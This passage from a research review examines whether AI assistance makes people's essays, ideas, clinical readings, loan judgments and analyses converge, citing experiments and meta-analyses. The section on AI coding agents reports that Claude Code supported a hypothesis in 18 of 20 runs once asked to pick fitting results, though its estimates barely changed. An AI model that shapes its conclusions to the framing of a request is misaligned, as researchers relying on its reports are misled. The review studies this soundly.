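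InstructGPT made the essays more alike, but GPT-3 had no significant effect, even though writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions and each model supplied about a third of the final text. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied. Its five continuations had an average similarity of 0.20 on a measure of shared wording, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. Everyone who used GPT-3 shared one model, so sharing a model alone isn't enough to make writers converge. The model must also give different people similar suggestions. This fits the later experiment, in which stories written with plots from ten AI personas were as varied as unaided ones.

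The extra similarity came from text that InstructGPT inserted. The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive than those in essays they wrote alone, which suggests the assistant hadn't changed how they wrote. But each essay took only about 15 minutes, and people's own writing might take longer to change.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether suggestions also make Indians' and Americans' writing more alike. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some participants to receive short suggestions from GPT-4o while typing.

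With suggestions, essays by people from the same country became more alike, and the similarity between essays by people from different countries rose even more. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indians' assisted essays moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted essays, while Americans' assisted essays moved only 0.12 closer to Indians' unassisted ones. Agarwal and colleagues treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, so their tests overstate how certain these results are.

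However, another of their analyses also suggests that the assistant made Indians' and Americans' writing more alike. They trained a simple statistical model to guess a writer's country from the embedding of an essay. It was right for 90.6% of the unaided essays and 83.5% of the assisted ones. For the emails, in which writers had no reason to mention national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions reduced Indians' errors no more than Americans'.

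Some of the content changed too. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, while none writing alone did. Indians who used the assistant to write about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described lights, sweets and family gatherings, but left out details of worship that appeared in unaided essays. But the share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them), and all these numbers are too small to show that the assistant changed anyone's preferences.

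### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School re-analysed five experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, in which ChatGPT had helped people produce more original and useful ideas. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, compared with none of the ideas from people who worked without it. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

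Across the five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons analyze the same data in different ways, so they provide less evidence than 45 separate experiments would. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

In Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches had the most unique concepts. In this case, ChatGPT narrowed people's ideas more than a search engine did. But a search for toys made of bricks and fans probably turns up nothing useful, so people may have had to rely on their own ideas. The difference could be much smaller for questions with an obvious top search result.

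Users may have caused part of the convergence themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* notes that participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts. If people paste in the experimenter's exact question, they all draw from the same set of likely answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) adds that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to assess individual creativity in everyday situations, such as choosing a gift, not the variety of ideas across a group. Someone who needs one good gift has no reason to avoid an idea that many other people might also have.

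### How large the effect is

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of separate studies by converting them to a common unit. For convergence, that unit is usually *d*, the difference between average similarity with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of the similarity scores. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the larger of two such analyses, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. A conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as *d* = 0.334. De Rooij and Biskjaer also checked for *publication bias*, the tendency of studies that find nothing to go unpublished, and concluded that it did not explain the effect.

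Suppose we pick an AI-assisted text and an unaided one at random, and score each for its similarity to the rest of its own group. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.334 means the AI-assisted text will have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. An effect of this size would be hard to notice in a handful of stories.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a much larger effect. The estimate is a Hedges' *g* (*d* corrected for small samples) of −0.86, which is negative because the study scored diversity instead of similarity. With an effect of that size, an AI-assisted text would have a higher similarity score than an unassisted one about 73% of the time. Help from AI also raised the creativity of individual work by 0.27.

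Several differences could explain the gap between 0.334 and 0.86. Holzner and colleagues' analysis covers 28 studies, but only four of them inform its diversity estimate, so one large result can change that estimate a lot. They searched for titles containing words such as "creativity" or "idea", which would miss the experiments by Padmakumar and He and by Agarwal and colleagues. One of the four studies also seems to compare people's stories with stories written entirely by language models, rather than stories people wrote with AI help. If so, it probably inflates the estimate, because stories that models write alone are much more alike than those people write with help.

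The newer analysis, however, includes some results that lower its average. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the analysis covers comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, which showed a small effect. The average effect in experiments where people choose whether to use an assistant may therefore be somewhat above 0.334, but there is little reason to think it is as high as 0.86.

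The size of *d* also depends on whether researchers analyze single pairs of texts or each writer's average similarity to everyone else. Suppose that AI raises average similarity by 0.04. If the similarities of single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.12, then *d* is 0.33. Writers' averages vary less than single pairs do. If their standard deviation is 0.06, the same rise gives a *d* of 0.67. Doshi and Hauser scored each whole story against its group, while Agarwal and colleagues scored pairs, so a larger *d* in one of these experiments need not mean more convergence.

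The kind of task also matters. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more narrowing when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they responded to a very open request, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Writing and visual art did not differ clearly from the open tasks. Less narrowing on open tasks may help explain why, in the experiment with parallel worlds, people who read ChatGPT's ideas for using a tire came up with *more* varied ideas of their own.

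A defined problem probably leads the assistant to the same few solutions each time. But if the problem is so narrow that unaided people also give similar answers, an assistant has little variety to remove. Meincke and colleagues suggest this is why one of the five brainstorming experiments showed no clear drop in variety. So convergence should be greatest on tasks where unaided people give different answers and the assistant mostly gives the same ones, as with the brick and the fan.

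De Rooij and Biskjaer also found tentative signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) raises the same concern.

### Arguments as well as wording

Padmakumar and He checked whether the essays made similar points or just used similar phrases. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to about seven key points, then grouped points that overlapped. The share of distinct points was lower with InstructGPT however strictly they grouped them, falling from 94% to 88% under one rule. In the median essay, the assistant had supplied about 40% of the key points, so it was contributing arguments as well as finishing sentences. The main measure of overlap counts shared words, so some of the drop could still reflect wording, but a measure based on embeddings gave the same result.

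Abdulhai and colleagues studied the use of an assistant only to revise arguments that people had written themselves. They had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit essays written by 86 students in 2021. The students had also revised their own essays, working from the same drafts and expert comments as the models. The students' revisions changed the essays slightly and in many different directions. The models made larger changes in one direction, which moved the essays into a part of the embedding space that contained no student essays. Many of the models' versions were also more favourable to self-driving cars than the drafts.

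This comparison avoids self-selection by heavy users, because every draft has both a human revision and an AI one. But the students had no chance to reject the models' edits, so the results show only what an assistant proposes. A careful writer might well undo a change to her conclusion if she noticed it.

The type of argument shifted too. Students often argued from personal experience, whereas the models tended to use statistics and logic. In a separate experiment, the researchers had people write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by the heaviest AI users contained about half as many pronouns as unaided ones and cited experts more often. These writers found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than unaided writers did, but were just as satisfied with them. If people are content with essays that don't sound like them, dissatisfaction alone is unlikely to stop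 the convergence.

About half of the people who had access to the model used it mainly for information or advice, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. These lighter users' essays varied about as much as those of people without AI. Because they chose to use it lightly, their essays can't prove that light use is harmless. But the result is consistent with Padmakumar and He's finding that the similarity came from text the model had written.

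The experiments with opinionated writing suggestions found that an assistant can also influence what people think, but the researchers had told the assistant which side to favour. When an assistant has no such instructions, the evidence that it makes people's written arguments more similar is stronger than the evidence that it makes their opinions more similar.

### Paying people to be original

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to make their writing distinctive, so their texts may have converged more than writing does outside experiments. Someone writing a college admissions essay, for example, has a strong reason to stand out and might rewrite the assistant's text in her own words.

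Jo and Raghavan tested this objection in two experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories of 250–350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100–125 words for a digital camera whose features were given in the instructions. Chance decided both whether a participant could chat with GPT-5-mini while writing and what earned a bonus:

| | Reward for originality | Reward for quality |
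|---|---|---|
| **With AI** | 50 stories, 100 pitches | 50 stories, 100 pitches |
| **Without AI** | 50 stories, 100 pitches | 50 stories, 100 pitches |

The originality bonus went only to the most original entries, from the top 2% to the top 25%, while the quality bonus went to everyone whose work met a set standard. Story writers had up to five minutes to plan before anyone could use the AI. The software saved each text every five seconds, so Jo and Raghavan could follow how it changed.

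Among participants with access to the AI, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. By the embedding measures, these first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted. Many of the story drafts began with someone waking up. Participants rarely accepted a draft unchanged. They edited it, asked for changes or wrote much of the text themselves, and the stories became steadily more varied during the session.

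Editing did not restore all the variety. Jo and Raghavan compared AI users with unaided writers under each reward in both experiments, using seven embedding models, for a total of 28 tests. In 19 of them, the AI users' final texts were significantly more alike. The AI users spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing their stories, compared with 20.6 for people without AI, so they hadn't simply rushed.

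AI users offered a bonus for originality wrote significantly more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality, on six of the seven embedding measures. Their pitches were still less varied than those of people writing alone. For the stories, most measures differed in the same direction, but none of the differences was significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people.

The objection that weak incentives exaggerate convergence holds only if rewarding originality adds more variety among AI users than among unaided writers, so that the difference between them shrinks. Unaided pitch writers responded to the originality bonus on three of the seven measures. AI users responded more strongly on six, but the extra response was significant on only three, and Jo and Raghavan had not planned this analysis in advance. These results give the objection some support. Weak incentives probably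 exaggerate convergence, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

Larger rewards might have removed more of the convergence, because a bonus on a short online task is worth far less than a place at a university. The experiments had no group paid a flat fee, so they can't show how much earlier studies overstated the effect. The two bonuses also differed in that only the originality bonus made people compete, and competition may have made them try harder.

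#### How the writers became more original

Writers rewarded for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. Jo and Raghavan measured this by finding phrases in each final text that had first appeared in the AI's replies. These phrases made up 67% of the median pitch when writers were rewarded for originality and 87% when they were rewarded for quality. Story writers who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI, while the stories of those who kept a lot were much more alike. This comparison isn't randomized, because writers chose how much to keep, but it matches the pattern in the essays about money and happiness.

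Better prompting seems to have mattered less than editing. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts than those rewarded for quality, but the variety of their stories did not increase to match. Pitch writers barely changed how they prompted, yet gained more variety. People who had used AI more tended to keep more of its text, which made their writing less varied. Convergence may therefore not fade as people get used to assistants, though experienced users might have had other aims, such as saving effort.

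People rewarded for originality got slightly lower grades from a language model that judged their texts on the same criteria as the quality bonus, such as organization. Lower quality does not fully explain the extra variety, because among pitches with the same grade, those written with AI for the originality bonus were still more varied than those written with AI for the quality bonus.

### Planning, writing, reviewing or revising

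People can restore some variety by editing, so the stage at which they do their own work may matter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* by dividing story writing into a chain of steps. Each story was planned, written, reviewed and revised, then reviewed and revised again. In some chains, a different person did each step. In others, GPT-4 Turbo did every step, or people did one kind of step and the model did the rest. In total, 333 people contributed.

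The table gives the diversity of the final stories, which is one minus their average similarity to other stories on the same theme from the same kind of chain.

| Who did the work | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People at every step | 0.53 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
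| AI at every step | 0.19 |

When a human planned the story, the chains recovered about half of the difference in variety between all-AI and all-human stories. Human revision recovered slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and those chains had two human revisers rather than one human planner. Human review recovered almost nothing. Reviewers could only comment, and the AI that then revised the story mostly kept the existing plot.

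The all-AI stories nevertheless received higher creativity ratings than the all-human ones, 5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale. Stories that people had revised scored 4.54, the lowest average among the mixed chains, while stories based on a human plan stayed close to the all-AI level. Li and colleagues therefore recommend human planning as the best compromise. With only about 24 chains of each kind, though, the differences in creativity among the mixed chains were not statistically significant.

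Changes between drafts help explain why the stories people wrote from AI plans ended up less varied than those AI wrote from human plans. The first drafts were about equally varied, but two rounds of AI revision reduced diversity by 0.076 in the human-written stories and by only 0.04 in the human-planned ones. A writer who asks an assistant to polish her finished story may therefore lose more of what makes it distinctive than one who gives the assistant her plot and lets it write the story.

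Contributors in the all-human chains often dropped parts of a story or changed what happened in it, while the model in the all-AI chains mostly paraphrased or added detail. The diversity of the all-AI stories rose slightly between the first draft and the last, by 0.024, but much of that increase probably came from new wording rather than changes to the plot.

Everyone in these chains was changing a stranger's work, and people may cut a stranger's story more readily than their own. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one might follow reviewers' comments more closely. But Jo and Raghavan's participants planned, wrote and revised their own stories with a newer model, and they also recovered much of the missing variety by changing what the AI had written.

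## Do professionals who use the same assistant reach more similar judgments?

Clinicians usually agree with one another more when they all see the same AI's output. Agreement rose in six of seven experiments that measured it, though one of those increases could be due to chance. In the study that allows the closest analysis, the extra agreement was on right answers. When the AI is wrong, however, many clinicians make the same mistake. There is less evidence from other professions. Bankers shifted their risk ratings toward an AI's, but this doesn't show how far their ratings moved toward one another's.

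### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same answer. It can look impressive when most cases are easy. Suppose two radiologists each report a fracture on 10 of 100 scans and agree on 90 scans. If they had picked their 10 scans at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

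Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If each had reported fractures on 50 scans, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80. Researchers often call κ values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two people, and *weighted* kappa gives partial credit for near misses. These versions can give very different values. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) reports weighted kappas of 0.83 to 0.90 for pairs of equally experienced readers, but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 for all six readers. Kappas are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies. For numerical judgments, such as prison sentences, the natural measure is the standard deviation of different people's judgments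 of the same case, averaged over cases.

Agreement between professionals is also different from agreement with a reference answer, because two doctors can match the reference equally often but be wrong about different patients. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports both measures for eight clinicians who, without AI, sorted 30 fictional patients by their risk of heart disease. Individual clinicians' kappas against the reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.44 on a related scale. Papers don't always separate these measures. The studies listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) variously compare clinicians with an expert panel, with one another, and with their own answers to a repeated case.

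Decision aids in medicine are often meant to increase agreement. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* describes 23 specialists who graded the same biopsies. In 36 of 87 cases, fewer than two thirds of them chose the same grade. A patient's grade can therefore depend on who looks at the slide, which is the kind of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want to remove.

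### Clinicians reading the same images

Most of these experiments use a *crossover* design, in which the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI, so each clinician serves as her own control. The two readings are usually some weeks apart so that she forgets the images.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists look for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones. Eight weeks after finishing, they read the images again with the AI's markings. Average agreement between pairs of radiologists (kappa) rose from 0.57 to 0.78, and the share of images they classified correctly rose from 84.6% to 91.6%.

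These figures are enough to separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error rate is therefore the share of cases on which both are wrong, plus half the share on which they disagree:

both wrong = (1 − accuracy) − (1 − agreement) / 2

The percentage agreement follows approximately from kappa and the share of images that the radiologists marked as fractured. For a typical pair, this gives:

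| Share of images | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 3% |
| One right, one wrong | 21% | 11% |

With AI, the radiologists agreed more on right answers and slightly less on wrong ones, even though the AI alone was less accurate than they were. On average, they changed their minds on 50 images, 37 times to the AI's answer, and 31 of those 37 changes were correct. They mostly withdrew false alarms. But all of them read without AI first, so practice may have contributed. Pauling and colleagues suggest adding control radiologists who read twice without AI.

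The largest rise in agreement comes from Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. Thirteen American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images, with and without AI, at least 28 days apart. Agreement rose from 0.26 without AI to 0.72 with it. These figures are values of Kendall's tau-b, though the paper's summary gives them as percentages. Tau-b measures how similarly two readers rank the images, not how often they give the same answer. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

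Smaller rises are more typical. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022), it rose from 0.51 to 0.61 among junior readers and from 0.54 to 0.61 among senior readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found rises of 0.03 to 0.06 at three levels of experience, none of them statistically significant.

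The table measures accuracy by *AUC* where a study reports it. The AUC is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Agreement, without and with AI | Accuracy, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pauling and colleagues | 0.57 and 0.78 | 84.6% and 91.6% |
| Morisset and colleagues | 0.26 and 0.72 | AUC 0.69 and 0.91 |
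| *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* | 0.49 and 0.61 | AUC 0.74 and 0.82 (less experienced readers) |
| *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* | 0.51 and 0.61 (juniors), 0.54 and 0.61 (seniors) | AUC 0.74 and 0.77 |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 0.58 and 0.57 | AUC 0.86 and 0.87 |

The exception is the study of prostate scans, in which six readers judged 100 patients. Neither agreement nor accuracy improved, probably because the readers hardly used the AI, changing only 35 of their 600 scores. They also saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own score, which may have anchored them to that score. Ponsiglione and colleagues note that Winkel and colleagues had earlier tested the same software with a break between readings, and that agreement then rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The two studies also differed in other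 ways, including the scoring rules, so the break may not explain the rise.

### When the AI is wrong

Accuracy can rise overall even as people start to share new mistakes. When an image had a fracture, Pauling and colleagues counted the radiologist as correct if they marked any fracture on it. When each fracture was counted separately, the average radiologist missed 41 of 206 without AI and 47 with it. The AI alone missed 80. Radiologists withdrew an average of 35 markings in agreement with the AI, and 16 of these had been real fractures. So they seem to have copied some of the AI's omissions, though they also raised far fewer false alarms.

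In the ultrasound study, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Physicians gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed and 76% of its false alarms. The AI's influence doesn't explain all of this agreement, because without AI the physicians missed 46% of all abnormalities and raised false alarms on 19% of normal findings. Images that mislead an AI may also be harder for people. Since every physician also read every image unaided, Morisset and colleagues could determine how much of the agreement came from the AI by checking how often each physician had made the same mistake alone.

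In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The researchers controlled the mistakes, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Two inexperienced radiologists would have given the same wrong rating to about 64% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, if nearly all the wrong ratings repeated the suggestion and the radiologists followed it independently of one another. But a real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust.

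*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a milder result. People interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points in that case, so less experienced people seem more likely to share the AI's mistakes.

Less experienced doctors may also have more to gain from following the AI. In the Singapore study, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, but only 55% of its disagreements with consultants. A consultant who adopted all of the AI's answers would therefore lose almost as many correct judgments as she gained, and colleagues who did the same would all make the same errors.

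### What accuracy scores leave out

Of fourteen experiments on professionals who get advice from an AI, seven measure agreement between the professionals. These are the five in the table, the Singapore study, and Winkel and colleagues' study. The other seven report accuracy, agreement with a reference answer, or distance from the AI. These are Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the experiment on X-ray feedback, and five described below. The fourteen are not a systematic sample, so the even split is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

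*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* compared three spine surgeons' answers only with a reference, not with each other. The surgeons sorted 50 X-rays into two classes according to how mature the patient's skeleton was. Their accuracy was 86%, 78% and 72% without AI, and 88%, 88% and 86% with it. These closer scores don't establish that the surgeons' answers became more similar, because how often two surgeons disagree also depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same X-rays.

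| The two junior surgeons, 50 X-rays | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 11 and 14 | 6 and 7 |
| Disagreements if their mistakes overlap as much as possible | 3 | 1 |
| Disagreements if none of their mistakes overlap | 25 | 13 |

Disagreements could have fallen from 25 to 1 or risen from 3 to 13. To find out what happened, readers would need a table with one row for each X-ray and columns for the correct answer, the AI's answer, and each surgeon's answer with and without AI. They could then count how often two surgeons were both right, were both wrong, and shared a mistake with the AI.

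Researchers already need this grid to calculate accuracy, so publishing it would take little extra work. But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies on finding nodules in lung scans, found that none of the studies it covered reported this data for individual readers and cases. For bowel examinations with a swallowed camera, *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* reports a kappa of 0.85 between readers and notes that other AI studies have not reported agreement.

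*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial, published in 2024, with the same gap. Fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with the model might have proposed more similar diagnoses, or missed the same ones, without any change in the median. The lists of diagnoses they wrote would show whether this happened.

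Closer agreement with a reference can be strong indirect evidence that professionals' judgments have converged. In 2020, *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* reported that AI raised 14 observers' agreement with an expert reference from 0.80 to 0.87. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, found a larger improvement when four radiologists used written reports to sort deposits in 400 neck arteries into six types. Their average accuracy rose from 69% to 90% with the language model DeepSeek-R1. Two radiologists who are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of arteries, whereas at 69% they might agree on as few as 39%. The radiologists therefore very probably converged. Wang and colleagues also present a rise in kappa from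 0.23 to 0.78 as greater consistency between readers, but this kappa measures agreement with the reference. Some of the convergence was on mistakes. Of the two junior radiologists' 800 classifications, 33 were right without AI but wrong with it.

These data could also help measure the sharing effect. All four radiologists classified the same arteries once with DeepSeek-R1 and once with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One could compare how often two radiologists agree when they use the same model and when they use different models. The other experiments compare using one AI with using none, so they measure only an access effect.

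### Bankers who share an AI

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the field experiment that comes closest to testing financial advisers. At one of Germany's largest savings banks, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, then did both again after seeing the AI's risk rating. Each banker could earn €10 for a correct recommendation from each round.

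The bankers shifted their judgments toward the AI's but did not simply copy them. Their final risk ratings were still 0.93 levels away from the AI's on average, and their recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. The final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's (3 percentage points lower, p = 0.23).

These results measure how far the bankers' ratings were from the AI's, not from one another's. The bankers still seem to have differed a good deal. In a second stage, Yang and colleagues gave customers the bankers' most common advice on each loan, partly to reduce "extensive variation and noise". About 11 bankers judged each loan (270 assessments of 24 loans), so the standard deviation of their risk ratings for each loan, before and after they saw the AI's, would show how much they converged. Since the loans had already been repaid or had defaulted, one could also check whether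 the bankers agreed more often on good loans or on bad ones.

Any convergence could spread to customers, who were more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. Researchers could test judges, lawyers and peer reviewers in the same way, by giving several of them the same file with and without an assistant. But a judge's sentence or a peer review rarely has an agreed correct answer, so such a test could show that people agreed more without showing whether they were right.

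### AI agents as analysts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents differ from one another when they do a whole analysis themselves. The agents studied whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with identical data. The human teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

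Alizadeh and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse the question 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. They compared the agents' analyses with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. For each statistical model, they recorded which of 174 possible choices were used, such as which countries to include. They scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of choices found in both by the number found in either. They also compared the estimates and written conclusions.

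| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity of two models' methods | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 teams | 2 of 20 runs | 3 of 20 runs |

The agents' methods and results varied, but in some respects less than people's did. Claude Code rarely found a positive effect, and its estimates were significantly less spread out than the human ones on three of seven outcomes. Both agents also varied less than people in their choice of countries. Codex matched the human teams in the number of models it ran, but its methods were much more alike than theirs by Alizadeh and colleagues' own similarity score. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Codex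 matched the human teams' methodological diversity.

The wording of the request affected the agents' conclusions more than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's support rose only from 3 runs to 5. Researchers who use the same agent could therefore get similar estimates but report opposite conclusions if their requests differ.

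None of this measures how much people converge when an assistant advises them, because they can reject or rework what it proposes. If twenty researchers handed the whole job to Codex and accepted the result, their methods would presumably be about as similar as those in Codex's twenty runs. If they only asked it for suggestions, their methods could be more or less varied than that. To measure the effect of advice, an experiment would have to give the data to human teams with and without an agent.

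Other studies have found that AI analysts disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the model and the instructions across three datasets, and separate runs often reached opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated an earlier many-analyst study with AI agents and then had AI reviewers assess the papers, but differences remained after the review. Where the analyses did become more alike, the agents seemed to be imitating example papers they had seen rather than responding to the reviewers' evaluations.

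## Do records from before and after ChatGPT show the same narrowing?

Records of writing mostly do. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, stories, local news and research abstracts have become more alike in style, and college admissions essays have become more alike in their ideas. Political comments and forecasts show no clear convergence, but in two of the three studies of them, the data end within about three months of the release, before most people had started using ChatGPT. Other things also changed around the same time, so none of these records can isolate ChatGPT's effect as well as an experiment could.

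### Standing in for a control group

A plain before-and-after comparison credits ChatGPT with every change since its release. An *interrupted time series* allows for trends that were already under way. Researchers measure something every month, fit a line to the months before the release, and extend that line past it. The usual model is

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃s

where t is the number of months since the series began, D is 0 before the release and 1 afterward, and s is the number of months since the release (0 before it). β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is a sudden jump, and β₃ is a change in the trend, so the slope after the release is β₁ + β₃. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) uses this model and divides each yearly change in slope by the feature's earlier standard deviation, which makes different features of writing comparable.

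Suppose the spread of a set of essays fell from 50 to 48 points in the two years before ChatGPT's release, and then to 43 in the two years after. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the 5-point drop to ChatGPT. An interrupted time series attributes only 3 points to it, because the earlier trend would have lowered the spread to 46 if it had continued. This estimate is correct only if the trend would have continued and nothing else changed it.

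*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in a comparison group that the tool did not reach from the change in the exposed group. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Such a comparison group is hard to find for ChatGPT, because it became available in much of the world at once. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a platform that added its own AI writing tool in particular countries, which made a comparison group easier to find. In those countries, petitions' vocabulary, reading level and length began to rise faster once the platform started testing the tool. When there is no suitable comparison group, researchers can use the same months of an earlier year as the control. This removes seasonal patterns but not the effects of events that happened in only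 one of the years.

The assumption about trends before ChatGPT can determine the result. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed the comments from the two political forums after correcting for length. When conservative and left-leaning users were modelled with separate earlier trends, the difference between them after ChatGPT was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. When they were modelled with one shared trend, the difference was −2.6, a large effect in the opposite direction to the one Liu first reported.

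### What else could have changed

The American midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had disrupted many trends shortly before that. Researchers can account for known events in their statistical models. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), for example, includes a separate term for March 2020 to June 2021 so that the pandemic doesn't distort the trend fitted to 1.8 million articles.

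Repeating the analysis with false release dates can help check whether events nobody thought of explain a change. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a study of punctuation in press releases, chose three such dates in advance, all before ChatGPT's release. Liu tried every date from April 2019 to October 2025, more than two thousand. About 40% produced a larger difference between the two groups than the true date did, so there was no reason to single out ChatGPT.

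The people writing may also have changed. In one of Liu's forums, authors who arrived after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of the later comments, and newcomers' comments were slightly more alike than established authors' comments. A forum can therefore converge without anyone changing how they write. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, and in Liu's data, established authors' comments did not become more alike.

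The way texts are stored can create a false trend. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. The papers from 2020 at first seemed to share many phrases because the same copyright notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for that year.

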